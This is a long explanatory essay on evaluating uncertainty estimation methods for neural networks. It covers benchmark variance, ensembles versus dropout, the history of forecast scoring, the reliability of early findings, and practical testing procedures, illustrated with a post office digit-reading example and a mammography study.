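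On the artificial data with 50 training examples, dropout scored better than the ensemble by an average of 0.015 over 50 runs. The runs averaged out most of the variation, so the probability that dropout was better on average was 1.000. But the minimum detectable difference was 0.021, which implies a standard deviation of 0.021 / 0.84 = 0.025. The true difference was therefore about 0.6 standard deviations, and a new experiment would put dropout ahead only about 72% of the time. Zhan and colleagues estimate that a single experiment would need at least 200 training examples to raise this to 80%.

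The same calculation gives rough estimates for the reversal on Energy if we use the published averages and standard deviations and treat the two methods' scores as independent. Dropout would win about 69% of single experiments with 50 examples, and the ensemble would win about 62% with 200. Two laboratories that each drew one sample of 50 would name different winners about 43% of the time, even if both reported their results accurately.

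The choice of test data adds further variation. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) studied a related problem in benchmarks that measure whether image classifiers and people make mistakes on the same pictures. They repeatedly resampled the test results to see how much the scores varied. The overall difference between people and machines remained, but many of the reported differences between machines were not statistically significant.

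### One run per method

Suppose two digit-recognition methods have true average log losses that differ by 0.01, and each method's loss has a standard deviation of 0.01 between runs. Comparing one run of each would pick the wrong method 24% of the time. With ten runs of each, the risk falls to about 1%. But if all the runs use the same training set, they show only which method is better on that set.

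Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Variances*, measured how misleading a single run can be. They trained each method 50 times at nine training-set sizes, from 10 to 2,000 examples, on six regression datasets. Each run used a new training sample as well as a new seed, so their main results combine both sources of variation, although they describe the problem as one of single-seed benchmarks.

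On Kin8nm with 500 examples, the score from one run of a five-network ensemble typically differed from the 50-run average by 28.7%, and it came within 10% of that average only about a quarter of the time. The typical difference for a plain network was 40.4%. For dropout, the typical difference never exceeded 9.7% on this dataset at any size.

The most striking figures are typical errors of 93.6% for a plain network and 91.4% for an ensemble, which Zhan and colleagues report at 100 examples on a dataset of bicycle rentals in Seoul. But the paper's own table of averages and standard deviations implies errors of about 50% for both. Even at 50%, a single run would be a poor estimate of a method's average performance.

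More data didn't always make the results steadier. On Kin8nm, the ensemble's average score worsened from 0.47 at 200 examples to 0.53 at 500, then improved to 0.23 at 1,000. At 2,000 examples the ensemble and dropout both averaged 0.19, so dropout's large lead at 500 had disappeared.

Zhan and colleagues trace part of this instability to the log loss used in training. When a network predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, this loss corrects the mean in proportion to (y − μ)/σ². If the mean is off by 1, the correction has size 1 when σ is 1, but only 0.01 when σ is 10. Training can therefore respond to a bad prediction by increasing σ, after which the mean improves very slowly.

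They tried a modified loss that makes the correction shrink with σ instead of σ², which would give 0.1 in this example. With that loss, the variation between runs of a plain network fell much more regularly as the training set grew. Training for longer or picking the best of several runs helped less. They found no comparable peaks in variation on four classification datasets, where networks don't predict a separate variance. The results are therefore strong reason to be cautious about small regression benchmarks, but they don't show that image classifiers have the same fault.

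### The ensemble claim that survives

Part of the case for ensembles is mathematical and doesn't depend on any benchmark. Suppose two networks assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 to the correct digit. Their log losses are 0.105 and 0.693, which average 0.399. If the post office averages the probabilities first, it gets 0.7, with a log loss of 0.357. The log loss of the averaged prediction is never worse than the average of the members' log losses, and the same is true of the Brier score and the continuous ranked probability score.

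The experiments with little data agree with this. *Unstable Rankings* tested 17 combinations of dataset and training size across four real datasets, and in 16 of them the probability that the ensemble beat a plain network was at least 0.95. But the mathematical guarantee compares an ensemble only with its average member, so a single member, a larger network, or a different method may still do better than the ensemble.

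The claim that ensembles beat other methods is too general without further conditions. With thousands of training examples and the same number of forward passes at prediction time, a well-tuned deep ensemble usually gives better probabilities than dropout or variational inference with the same type of network. Its advantage in calibration tends to be larger when photographs are heavily distorted. The evidence doesn't establish that it beats a single larger network with the same total computation, or that it is the best choice when data are scarce.

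In their 2026 survey, Gillis and Trappenberg say that methods combining several distinct solutions "consistently give the strongest uncertainty". "Consistently" is too strong, because dropout often won on small regression datasets and ensembles could fail with pretrained language models.

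## Whether a field's youth is a reason for caution

A reader could doubt the word "consistently" without examining any experiments, just because research on uncertainty in deep learning is young. Researchers revise a young field's early findings more often than its later ones, so by this argument the field's findings deserve less confidence than their wording suggests.

Both premises are partly true, but a field's age matters mostly to readers who know nothing else about a finding, and better evidence is usually available.

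### Age and maturity

Gillis and Trappenberg's timeline of methods has 37 entries, 33 of them from 2015 or later and 20 from 2020 or later. It makes the field look slightly younger than it is. For example, it dates conformal prediction to 2023, the year of a well-known tutorial, although Vladimir Vovk and colleagues published a book on the method in 2005.

A field's age is only a rough guide to its maturity, since a field could mature in ten years or still be immature after a hundred. In a mature field, researchers have measured the same quantities in the same way for long enough to compare results across years. They repeat each other's experiments and usually get the same results, and they agree on which baselines a new method has to beat.

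By these tests, uncertainty research is still immature in several respects. Steiner complains that its literature is small and "doesn't always replicate", that its comparisons use toy problems, that every method has a dozen variants, and that papers sometimes use completely different metrics. But researchers do share some standards, since most know the same few scores and accept deep ensembles as a baseline.

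### What a century did for weather forecasting

Meteorologists have argued about how to grade forecasts since the nineteenth century, and their history shows how far a field can come to agree over time. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, traces the argument to J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps, who in the spring of 1884 forecast whether conditions in each of 18 districts favoured tornadoes. He predicted a tornado 100 times and was right 28 times. He predicted no tornado 2,703 times and was wrong 23 times.

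Finley reported the percentage of correct forecasts, which was 96.6% overall. Two months later, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that anyone could have scored 98.2% by always predicting "no tornado". Gilbert and others soon proposed replacements for this measure. In the table, a hit is a tornado that Finley predicted, and a miss is one that he didn't.

| Score | Definition | Finley | Always "no tornado" |
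|---|---|---|---|
| Finley, 1884 | correct forecasts / all forecasts | 0.966 | 0.982 |
| Gilbert's first, 1884 | hits / (hits + misses + false alarms) | 0.228 | 0 |
| Gilbert's second, 1884 | the same, after subtracting the hits expected by chance | 0.216 | 0 |
| Peirce, 1884 | share of tornadoes predicted − share of tornado-free cases with a false alarm | 0.523 | 0 |
| Doolittle, 1888 | correct forecasts / all forecasts, after subtracting those expected by chance | 0.355 | 0 |

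The four replacements all give zero to a forecaster who never predicts a tornado, but they can rank other forecasters differently. Suppose a rival had predicted 200 tornadoes and been right 35 times. The rival would beat Finley on Peirce's score, by 0.626 to 0.523, but lose to him on Gilbert's second score, by 0.216 to 0.148. The rival gives warning of seven more tornadoes but raises 93 more false alarms. Whether the extra warnings justify the extra false alarms depends on how much harm a false alarm does and how much a warning prevents.

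Some of the participants understood this. In 1890, a writer named Nichols argued that a warning is justified at a lower probability when a correct one is worth more relative to the harm of a false one. The post office uses the same reasoning when it sends a letter to the clerk because of a small chance of an expensive mistake. In 1893, the climatologist Wladimir Köppen wrote that expressing the worth of a prediction in a single number was almost as impossible as doing so for a person or a nation.

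Later meteorologists largely overlooked this work and reinvented several of the scores. Gilbert's first score was reintroduced as the "threat score" in 1949 and the "critical success index" in 1975. Doolittle's score of 1888 is now known as the Heidke skill score, after a paper from 1926. Murphy, an authority on the subject, admits that he didn't know Doolittle had published it first until he studied the history.

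Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, begins by noting that forecast verification had been controversial for more than half a century. He worried that forecasters would "hedge", or misstate their beliefs to get a better score. The Brier score removes that temptation for probability forecasts. He also checked a series of 85 rain forecasts and found that when the forecasters put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained only half the time.

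Better scores did not end the arguments. According to the catalogue summary of *How "Good" is a Forecast?*, a 1972 report in the archive of the US weather agency NOAA, the arguments had "raged" since routine forecasting began. In 1993, Murphy tried to explain why they arose by distinguishing three ways a forecast can be good. A forecast is consistent if it matches what the forecaster believes, has quality if it matches what happens, and has value if it helps someone make a better decision.

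The World Meteorological Organization's Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research lists nine aspects of forecast quality from Murphy's essay. It gives a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season as an example of high quality but little value. Murphy also noted that when people measure quality by too few of these aspects, a forecast can gain quality and lose value.

Meteorologists learned only in 2008 that two properties they wanted in a score were incompatible. A score is proper if honest probabilities get the best expected score, and equitable if all forecasts made without skill get the same expected score. Jolliffe and Stephenson proved in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* that no score calculated by averaging the scores of individual forecasts can be both.

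A simple case shows how propriety and equitability conflict. Suppose it rains on 30% of days and a forecaster can't tell one day from another. Forecasting 30% every day takes no skill, and neither does forecasting 50%. A strictly proper score must rate 30% as better, because that is what the forecaster believes. The Brier score, counting each squared error once, averages 0.21 for the 30% forecast and 0.25 for the 50% forecast, where lower is better. An equitable score would rate them equally. Jolliffe and Stephenson think propriety matters more for probability forecasts, but note that giving up equitability leaves no unique zero point for skill.

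Meteorologists did come to agree that the percentage of correct forecasts is misleading for rare events. They generally consider propriety highly desirable and routinely compare forecasts with simple references, such as the long-run frequency of rain or the assumption that tomorrow will be like today. They did not agree on one best score, and Murphy says they now generally understand that none exists for forecasts with more than two categories.

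This history suggests that some of the disagreement in deep learning has little to do with the field's age. Researchers may never agree on one score for uncertainty, because users want different things from it. The lack of a shared protocol is a better sign of immaturity, since meteorologists with different purposes could still agree on which simple forecasts to beat.

### Old mathematics and new networks

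One reply to the argument from youth is that the field isn't young. Bayesian neural networks date from the 1990s, and the Brier score dates from 1950.

This reply is correct about the mathematics. Log loss provably rewards true probabilities whether the forecaster is a person or a neural network, and the proof doesn't need further testing. But the proof doesn't establish which method will score best on photographs. Claims of that kind depend on experiments with particular networks, and most of those experiments are recent.

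Old ideas can also fail in new settings. In Vector Institute's *The known unknowns*, Geoff Pleiss, who helped test temperature scaling in 2017, says researchers used to think that making models more diverse would give better information about uncertainty. This intuition came from classical statistics and earlier machine learning, but he calls it "entirely incorrect" for large neural networks.

Old lessons help only if people use them. Brier warned in 1950 that a close match between stated and observed probabilities is not enough to show that forecasts are useful. A reader also needs to know how often the forecaster gives each probability. Model A had the best ECE of the three digit readers, even though it gave every letter the same probability. Researchers still adopted ECE as a standard measure for neural networks 65 years after Brier's warning.

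### How many positive findings are true?

The best-known argument for the second premise comes from John Ioannidis, a medical researcher, in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (2005). He calculates what share of positive findings are true from three quantities. R is the prior odds, meaning the number of true hypotheses that researchers test for every false one. Power is the chance that a study detects a true effect, and α is the chance that it reports an effect where there is none:

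share true = (power × R) / (power × R + α)

Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses with R = 0.25, so that 200 are true and 800 false. With a power of 0.8, they detect 160 of the true ones. With α = 0.05, they also get 40 false positives. Of the 200 positive findings, 160 (80%) are true.

Ioannidis then adds bias, u, which is the share of results that should have been negative but that researchers report as positive anyway, for example by choosing a favourable analysis:

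share true = R × (power + u × (1 − power)) / [R × (power + u × (1 − power)) + α + u × (1 − α)]

With u = 0.3, the researchers also report as positive 12 of the 40 true effects they missed and 228 of the 760 false hypotheses that correctly tested negative. As a result, only 172 of their 440 positive findings are true, or 39%.

Neither formula includes the field's age, so age can matter only indirectly, if young fields test less plausible ideas, run smaller studies or allow more freedom in analysis. Ioannidis argues that findings are less reliable in "hot" fields, where many teams pursue the same result, but a field of any age can be hot. If ten teams test each of the 1,000 hypotheses and one positive result is enough for publication, nearly all of the 200 true hypotheses will get at least one, and so will about 321 of the false ones. The share of true findings then falls to 0.38, even without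 bias.

Steven Goodman and Sander Greenland objected in 2007 that the calculation treats all statistically significant results alike, although a result far beyond the threshold is much stronger evidence than one that barely reaches it. They also argued that the pessimistic conclusion results largely from the amount of bias assumed. The example above supports this second point, since most of its false findings come from the bias term, u. In 2014, Leah Jager and Jeffrey Leek estimated from published p-values in five leading medical journals that only about 14% of the positive findings were false. Ioannidis disputed their method, in part because they took the p-values from abstracts, where authors put their most striking results.

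### Applying the formula to benchmarks

Papers that compare uncertainty methods often use no significance threshold. Suppose 200 of 1,000 new methods are better than the baseline and 800 are equally good. Researchers claim an improvement whenever the new method scores higher in a single run. The 800 equal methods would win half the time, which gives 400 false claims. If the 200 better methods win 76% of the time, as in the earlier example with two digit-recognition methods, they would produce 152 true claims. Only 28% of the 552 claimed improvements would be real.

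These numbers are invented, and they are probably too pessimistic for a paper that tests several datasets with many runs. Bias is the easier part to recognise in practice. Researchers raise u when they tune a new method carefully and the baseline carelessly, or when they judge a language model's answers with a correctness function that favours their method.

The formula also fits less well because it divides findings into true and false. On the building-energy data in the previous section, dropout did better than a deep ensemble when both were trained on 50 examples, but worse when they were trained on 200. "Dropout beats ensembles" would be correct for the first experiment but wrong for the second. A finding can therefore fail even if nobody made an error, because its wording covers more cases than the experiment did.

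### Early results and later ones

Ioannidis and Thomas Trikalinos (2005) studied how evidence changes over time in 44 collections of studies on links between genes and disease and 37 on medical treatments. In genetics, the most extreme disagreements between studies tended to come early, a pattern they call the Proteus phenomenon. The pattern was weaker for treatments, so it doesn't apply equally to all new topics. There is some reason to expect deep learning to behave more like genetics, because benchmark experiments are quick to run, as genetic studies can be when a laboratory already has the samples.

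Selective publication alone can make first results too large. Suppose a new method improves a score by 0.01 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.01 across experiments, and researchers publish only improvements above 0.015. The published improvements will average about 0.021, more than twice the true value. Later researchers who test the method for other reasons and report whatever they find will get about 0.01 on average, so the method will seem to have become worse.

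This would happen in a field of any age, because it depends on whether a result is the first of its kind. Psychology was well over a century old when the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 of its published studies in 2015. Of the original studies, 97% had reported a statistically significant effect, but only 36% of the repetitions found one.

So there is decent evidence that first reports are often too strong, but much less evidence that young fields as a whole are worse than old ones. Two well-known findings about neural networks show how researchers in this field have revised early results.

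### "Modern networks are poorly calibrated"

Guo and colleagues reported in 2017 that modern neural networks, unlike older ones, are poorly calibrated. A five-layer network with a 1990s design had an average confidence close to its accuracy, while the 110-layer network described earlier was far too confident. Deeper and wider networks tended to be worse calibrated.

They suggested that a large network can learn to classify nearly all its training examples correctly and then keep reducing its training loss by becoming more confident. That confidence is too high on new examples, where the network makes more mistakes. For the post office's digit, the network's scores of 4, 3 and 1 gave the 7 a probability of 0.705. Doubling all three scores keeps the same answer but raises the probability to 0.879, and if the digit is a 7, the log loss falls from 0.35 to 0.13.

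The finding soon became general knowledge. In their 2021 survey, Gawlikowski and colleagues wrote that "it is known that deeper networks tend to be overconfident", citing earlier work. The same year, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues compared newer image classifiers in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. Some of the most recent and accurate ones, especially those that did not use convolutions (the small pattern detectors of earlier image networks), were among the best calibrated. Within a family of models, larger ones were slightly worse calibrated on familiar data but better on shifted data. Neither size nor the amount of pretraining fully explained the differences between families, so the researchers concluded that architecture was important.

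In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found that several large pretrained image models tended to be underconfident rather than overconfident on familiar data. Calibration varies among language models too. Steiner describes the base version of GPT-4 as very well calibrated, even on test questions it had never seen. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) gives the base version an ECE of 0.007 on a set of exam questions, but 0.074 after the further training that made it into an assistant.

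Some networks are still overconfident, including the small regression networks that Zhan and colleagues trained in 2026. Gillis and Trappenberg still introduce their 2026 survey by stating that conventional networks lack reliable uncertainty estimates. That is reasonable as a general warning to check a network's estimates, but out of date as a prediction that a particular new network will be overconfident.

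As far as these later studies show, the 2017 measurements were sound. They described networks that were modern in 2017, but readers took "modern" to include later networks too. This mistake could matter in practice, because someone who lowers confidence scores by habit would make an underconfident network's calibration worse.

### The cold posterior effect

The second case began with an embarrassing result for Bayesian neural networks. In *How Good Is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) found that careful sampling from the posterior gave worse predictions than ordinary training. Predictions improved when they sharpened the posterior with a temperature T below 1:

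sharpened posterior ∝ (p(D | w) × p(w))^(1/T)

Unlike the temperature in temperature scaling, this temperature acts on the distribution over weights. For the earlier coin, which landed heads 7 times in 10, the posterior's standard deviation was 0.13 with a prior that treats all chances of heads as equally likely. With T = 0.1, the posterior is the same as after 70 heads in 100 tosses, and its standard deviation is 0.045. In a "cold" posterior, every observation therefore counts several times. If the prior and the model of the data were right, this should make predictions worse on average, so the improvement suggested that something in the usual set-up was wrong.

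Researchers soon proposed several explanations. Wenzel and colleagues suspected the prior. Laurence Aitchison (2021), in *A Statistical Theory of Cold Posteriors in Deep Neural Networks*, suggested the cause was how people build datasets. Suppose three people label a smudged digit, and each has an 80% chance of reading it as a 7 and a 20% chance of reading it as a 1. The chance that all three read it as a 7 is 0.8³, or 0.512, and the chance that all three read it as a 1 is 0.2³, or 0.008. If the dataset keeps only digits on which all three agree, 98.5% of the surviving labels for such smudges are 7s. Each surviving label provides as much evidence as three ordinary ones, but the standard calculation counts it once. Setting T to 1/3 would correct for that.

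Izmailov and colleagues then ran their much more exact sampler and found little sign of the effect. They attributed most of it to data augmentation, which trains the network on flipped or cropped copies of each image. The Bayesian formula has no obvious place for such copies. Without augmentation, their posterior classified CIFAR-10 photographs more accurately than a plain network did, so the earlier result did not hold in general.

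Even that did not settle the cause. Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021) showed that augmentation, selective labelling and a poor prior can each produce the effect without the others, and concluded that a single simple cause or fix was unlikely. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2024) proposed a more general explanation, that cold posteriors help when the ordinary posterior underfits, that is, doesn't fit the training data closely enough.

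Researchers can still reproduce the original observation under the original conditions, but they now interpret it as a sign that some part of the set-up doesn't match the data, rather than as a possible fault in Bayesian neural networks. Readers would have gone too far if they had concluded in 2020 that Bayesian methods don't work for deep networks, or in 2021 that augmentation fully explained the observation.

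### Findings that lasted

These cases are well known because researchers revised the findings, so we can't use them to estimate how often results in this field fail. Estimating that would require a list of claims drawn up before anyone knew which would last.

Several early findings have lasted. For example, Hendrycks and Gimpel observed in 2016 that softmax confidence helps identify wrong answers. This held up in tests by Jaeger and colleagues in 2022 and by Hofman and colleagues in 2026.

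Temperature scaling has also held up, as has the finding that it works less well on heavily distorted photographs. In 2025, Hekler and colleagues found that recalibration after training worked well for their underconfident models on familiar data but became unreliable when the data shifted severely. The 2017 models were overconfident, so this result is more convincing than a repeat on similar networks would have been.

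These findings are modest descriptions of tendencies and simple corrections, and none of them identifies a best method. Other researchers also had a practical reason to repeat them, since softmax confidence and temperature scaling are very easy to add to a comparison. A complicated method that needs weeks of computation gets fewer independent tests, so claims about it may go unrevised for longer without being any more reliable.

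### What youth adds to direct evidence

Some extra doubt is reasonable when a reader knows only that a claim comes from a young field, but that doubt should shrink as evidence about the claim itself comes in. Suppose a reader would give a typical claim a 50% chance of being true in a mature field but only 20% in a young one. Three independent experiments then support the claim, each with a result four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Together they multiply the odds by 64, which raises the two probabilities to 98% and 94%. The difference between them falls from 30 percentage points to about 4.

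The calculation assumes that the three experiments are independent. If they all used the same test photographs and the same poorly tuned baseline, the second and third would add much less evidence. This concern applies to the claim that deep ensembles are best, because many of the studies supporting it share datasets. But the concern comes from examining the studies, and it would be just as serious in an old field.

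A field's youth may still be a reason for caution beyond what its papers show, because some faults go unnoticed until someone thinks to look for them. Softmax confidence had been a standard baseline for years before Jaeger and colleagues pointed out that rounding could make it look worse than it was. Readers of the earlier comparisons could not have allowed for that by counting datasets or random seeds. A recent finding has had less time for such problems to come to light, though time helps only if people are testing the finding.

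Caution can also cost money. Suppose the post office's machine reads 1,000 letters and gets 50 wrong, and a misrouted letter costs ten times as much as having a clerk check one. Sorting every letter without a clerk costs as much as 500 checks, while checking every letter costs 1,000. A published uncertainty estimate is supposed to find 30 of the 50 mistakes among the 100 least certain letters. Using it would mean paying for 100 checks and 20 misrouted letters, which together cost as much as 300 checks.

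If the post office suspects that the published result is exaggerated, it might assume that using the estimate will catch only 15 mistakes. The cost is then 450, which is still lower than the cost without the estimate. The estimate is worth using unless it catches fewer than 10 mistakes, and picking 100 letters at random would catch 5 on average. Even heavy doubt about the research is therefore not a reason to reject the method in this case, though it could be if the clerk cost more or the mistakes cost less.

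Waiting for the field to mature also has drawbacks, and the wait may never end. Meteorologists needed only two months to see what was wrong with Finley's percentage, but more than a century later they were still proving that some of the properties they wanted in a score were incompatible.

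## How a practitioner should weigh the evidence

A post office choosing a digit reader can't wait for researchers to agree. It has to sort letters tomorrow, with some machine and some rule for which ones to send to a clerk. If its managers draw no conclusion from the research, they are choosing to keep the machine and rule they already have.

A cautious conclusion is limited to the task, data and score tested, states a degree of confidence, and is open to correction by a test on the user's own data. For example, the managers might write: "On ImageNet, a deep ensemble detected far foreign images with an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.78 for a plain network. We are 70% confident that an ensemble will also be better at flagging marks that aren't digits, and we will check this on 500 such marks from our own post." The 70% is a judgment, but writing it down lets colleagues challenge it.

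### Steiner's verdict on ensembles

Charlie Steiner wrote *Neural uncertainty estimation review article (for alignment)* for researchers trying to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Its newest references are from 2023. On which method is best, he writes, "Tentatively, it's training an ensemble." He adds that evidential networks and similar models have unexplored potential. His reasons for doubt, described earlier, are toy problems, a small literature with uneven replication, many variants and inconsistent metrics.

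The complaint about toy problems is weaker in 2026, because researchers have now compared around twenty methods on ImageNet and tested distribution shifts that occur in practice. But the most thorough measurements of variation between training runs still come from small networks. The literature is also no longer small. Steiner wanted benchmarks on language models, and Ou and colleagues have since compared 21 methods on such models. Replication is mixed, with softmax confidence and temperature scaling holding up better than rankings of methods.

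The problem of variants has grown. Gillis and Trappenberg list more than thirty entries in their timeline, and they separate the method that produces a predictive distribution from the measure that summarizes its uncertainty. Ten methods and four measures give 40 combinations, and a paper may test only a few of them. The complaint about metrics still applies in full, since Hofman and colleagues repeat it in 2026.

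Steiner's verdict meets part of the definition of a cautious conclusion. He says how firmly he holds it and what makes him doubt it, but he doesn't say what task or score "best" refers to. A version that fits the later evidence would be: "With thousands of training images, an ensemble will probably have a lower log loss than a single network of the same type, but will take several times as much computation."

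He also says that all the methods he discusses were "pretty close" in the more thorough comparisons. That may matter more to a practitioner than which method ranked first, because a small advantage may not justify training a dozen networks. The evidence supports his hopes for evidential networks less well, since they have a poor record at detecting images unlike their training data.

### From the decision to the method

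Sicking and colleagues start with a requirement in ordinary language. In one of their examples, a factory camera inspects products and passes uncertain cases to a person, and fewer than 1 in 10,000 products may leave with a defect. They turn each measurable requirement into an acceptance criterion that specifies the data, the measure of quality and the threshold. For the post office, one criterion might be that the machine misroutes at most 1% of the December letters it sorts alone, and another that it sends the clerk at most 10% of all letters.

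The criteria include a threshold because even the best of several methods may not be good enough. Writing the criteria before the comparison keeps the tester from choosing a score that favors a preferred method. The criteria should also account for the harm mistakes would cause.

Official documents largely let developers choose which score to use. DIN SPEC 92005 does this for calibration. IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft from an international forum of medical device regulators, asks manufacturers to choose metrics relevant to a device's intended use. The draft is neither regulation nor guidance. In September 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration was still asking the public how to measure the performance of medical devices that use AI, according to Knobbe Martens' *How to Measure Performance for AI-Enabled Medical Devices*.

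The evidence in the earlier sections suggests these choices:

| Use of the estimate | Score to put first |
|---|---|
| Decide whether to check each letter, with known costs | Total cost of checks and misrouted letters |
| Decide whether to check each letter, with unknown costs | Log loss and Brier score |
| Choose a fixed number of letters to check | Share of mistakes among the letters chosen |
| Give a range for a parcel's weight | Coverage and width for each type of parcel |
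| Set aside marks that aren't digits | Share flagged at an acceptable rate of false alarms |

The first method to test is a properly tuned plain network, both with and without temperature scaling, because scaling can improve probabilities without improving their order. With more than two classes, it can change which of two images looks more uncertain, which may be why it slightly lowered the selective prediction score on ImageNet. A developer may therefore want the scaled probabilities for calculating costs and the original ones for choosing which letters to check.

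A method that needs more computation should replace this baseline only if it does better on local data. The developer can try many methods without programming each one by using software such as *Torch-Uncertainty* (2025) or Hofman and colleagues' probly. Two alternatives that use only one network, deterministic uncertainty quantification and the variational Bayesian last layer, came close to the ensembles at active learning on CIFAR-10.

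A method's settings matter as well as the choice of method. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025), which examined methods for analysing pulse signals from light sensors, recommends deciding which form of uncertainty the task needs, then testing each method with a range of settings, such as different dropout rates. It also advises checking reliability both locally and on average.

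Suppose a plain network and an ensemble each read the same 10,000 letters and send 1,000 of them to the clerk. The plain network misroutes 120 letters and the ensemble 100. If a misrouted letter costs as much as ten checks, the ensemble saves the cost of 200 checks, and it is worth using if the extra computing costs less than that. The saving could be luck, so the tester counts the letters that only one system misrouted. If the plain network alone misrouted 50 and the ensemble alone misrouted 30, two equally good systems would produce a split at least this uneven about 3% of the time.

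That calculation applies to two machines chosen in advance. Picking the winner from many candidates makes it look better than it is, a problem Steiner mentions, known as the optimizer's curse. If twenty methods are equally good and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.01, the highest score will on average be 0.019 too high. The post office should therefore pick the winner on one set of letters and measure its advantage on another.

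The test letters should include the changes that the post office expects. *UQMIA* (2026), a tutorial on uncertainty in medical imaging, teaches a simple version of this test, in which learners distort X-ray images and check whether each method's uncertainty separates the distorted images from ordinary ones. Artificial damage is easy to make, but real examples, such as Christmas cards or letters from a new scanner, are better. Sicking and colleagues suggest collecting cases that are clearly inside the intended range, clearly outside it and on the border. They note that an uncertainty estimate usually has to work on a wider range of inputs than the network itself, because it has to show when the network can't handle an input.

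The tester should train each finalist several times and report more than one score. The tester can calculate the minimum detectable difference in advance to check whether the planned experiment is large enough to reveal a gap that matters.

Testing continues after release. IMDRF lists poor calibration among the risks of using a device in a different context from the one where it was validated, and recommends monitoring performance in use. At the post office, the clerk could check 200 random letters a week from those the machine sorted alone. If the true error rate is 1%, seven or more mistakes will turn up by chance in fewer than one week in 200, so that many would be a good reason to test the machine again.

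### How much of a reported gain to expect

A developer has to decide which published methods are worth testing locally. Suppose a paper reports that a new method raises the AUROC for detecting errors by 0.03, with a standard error of 0.02. Suppose also that the true gains of such methods are centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.01. This spread is plausible because most methods in the ImageNet comparison by Mucsányi and colleagues came within 0.014 of a plain network.

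The best estimate lies between the reported gain and the typical gain of zero. If both the true gains and the errors follow bell curves, the weight on the reported gain is

weight = 0.01² / (0.01² + 0.02²) = 0.2

estimate = 0.2 × 0.03 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.006

Statisticians call this shrinkage, and Zhan and colleagues use the same formula in the statistical model behind their rankings. The remaining uncertainty has a standard deviation of about 0.009, so the method has a 75% chance of being better at all. That may justify a local test if the method is cheap to run, but it isn't a good reason to buy five times as much computing power.

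The answer depends on both assumptions. If the researchers repeated the experiment until the standard error fell to 0.005 and still found a gain of 0.03, the weight would be 0.8 and the estimate 0.024. If true gains had a standard deviation of 0.02, the original result would give an estimate of 0.015. If the researchers ran the comparison several times but published only the best result, even 0.006 is too high.

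### What a test without errors can show

Suppose the machine sorts 150 test letters without the clerk and gets them all right. Its true error rate is probably still not zero. If the rate were 2%, the chance of 150 correct readings in a row would be 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 5%. The test therefore gives an upper limit of about 2% with 95% confidence. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives a quick approximation of this limit.

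This is reassuring for a post office that can tolerate a 10% error rate. A factory that allows only 1 defective product in 10,000 would need to see about 30,000 accepted products without a defect to reach the same confidence.

The limit applies only if future letters resemble the test letters. If 20 of the 150 had typed digits, the limit for those letters alone is about 14%, and a large increase in typed letters could raise the overall error rate well above 2%. The tester must also set the confidence threshold before looking at these 150 results. Raising the threshold until no mistakes remain would guarantee a perfect score without making the next letter any less likely to be misread.

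### A test in breast screening

A Dutch study by Sarah Verboom and colleagues followed much of this procedure. They built a model that gives each mammogram a probability of cancer and an estimate of the model's own uncertainty. When the uncertainty was low, the model's output alone determined whether the woman was recalled for more tests. Otherwise, two radiologists read the images. According to The ASCO Post's *Hybrid AI Approach With Uncertainty Quantification for Mammography Reading*, the researchers tested this on 41,469 examinations that were new to the model, and divided them into two groups to set the thresholds.

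HealthDay's *AI Mammography Interpretation Model With Uncertainty Quantifications Can Reduce Radiologist Workload* (2025) reports that researchers compared eight measures of uncertainty. Healthcare in Europe gives results for one of them, the entropy of the average cancer score for the most suspicious region. With this measure, the system found 6.6 cancers and recalled 23.7 women per 1,000 examinations, similar to the rates when two radiologists read every image. If the score is the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, this entropy ranks cases in the same order as plain confidence. Radiology Business' *‘Hybrid’ AI reading strategy cuts radiologists’ mammography workload by nearly 40%* reports that radiologists' work fell by about 38%.

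These results come from stored mammograms taken between 2003 and 2018, so they don't show how radiologists would work with the system. The full dataset contained only 366 cancers, which makes it hard to rule out a small drop in detection. In RSNA's *AI Improves Mammogram Interpretation*, Verboom says "We're not there yet" on letting AI send some women home without a radiologist looking at their images, and that the next step should ideally be a trial with new patients. She told AJMC (2025) that she expects the method to be useful in other countries but that the numbers will differ. In the United States, for example, usually only one radiologist reads each mammogram.

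### When stakes are high, data are scarce or inputs are new

When the stakes are high, a practitioner should require more evidence before letting a machine act alone. Average scores can hide rare but severe errors, so Sicking and colleagues suggest also measuring the worst part of the error distribution. They note that slightly overestimating uncertainty can provide a safety margin when the estimate triggers an action. However, this also sends more cases to people. IMDRF warns that people may trust a device too much or tire of checking its output. A hospital should therefore test the doctors and the system together, including on cases where the system is confidently wrong.

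When local data are scarce, the plain network is a weaker starting point. In the small regression experiments by Zhan and colleagues, ensembles nearly always beat it, and training five small networks takes little compute. A local test may be too small to show whether the ensemble is better than other methods, so results from similar problems deserve more weight.

The choice of score also changes when there are few training examples. Zhan and colleagues found that the continuous ranked probability score was then much steadier than log loss, and that interval coverage was unreliable below 100 examples. With 50 examples, the standard deviation of coverage between runs was 4.7 percentage points for Monte Carlo dropout and 16.9 for a method that fits a bell curve to weights saved late in training. Conformal prediction's coverage stayed near the target on two real datasets but fell well short on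 two others, so practitioners still need to check it on their own data.

The hardest case is an input unlike anything in the tests. If the post office starts receiving letters in an unfamiliar script, neither the published rankings nor its own 2% limit applies to them. The post office should send those letters to the clerk until it has enough labelled examples for a new test. An ensemble may not give enough warning, because networks of the same type can make the same mistake. Steiner suggests combining networks with different architectures, which would at least give them fewer assumptions in common.

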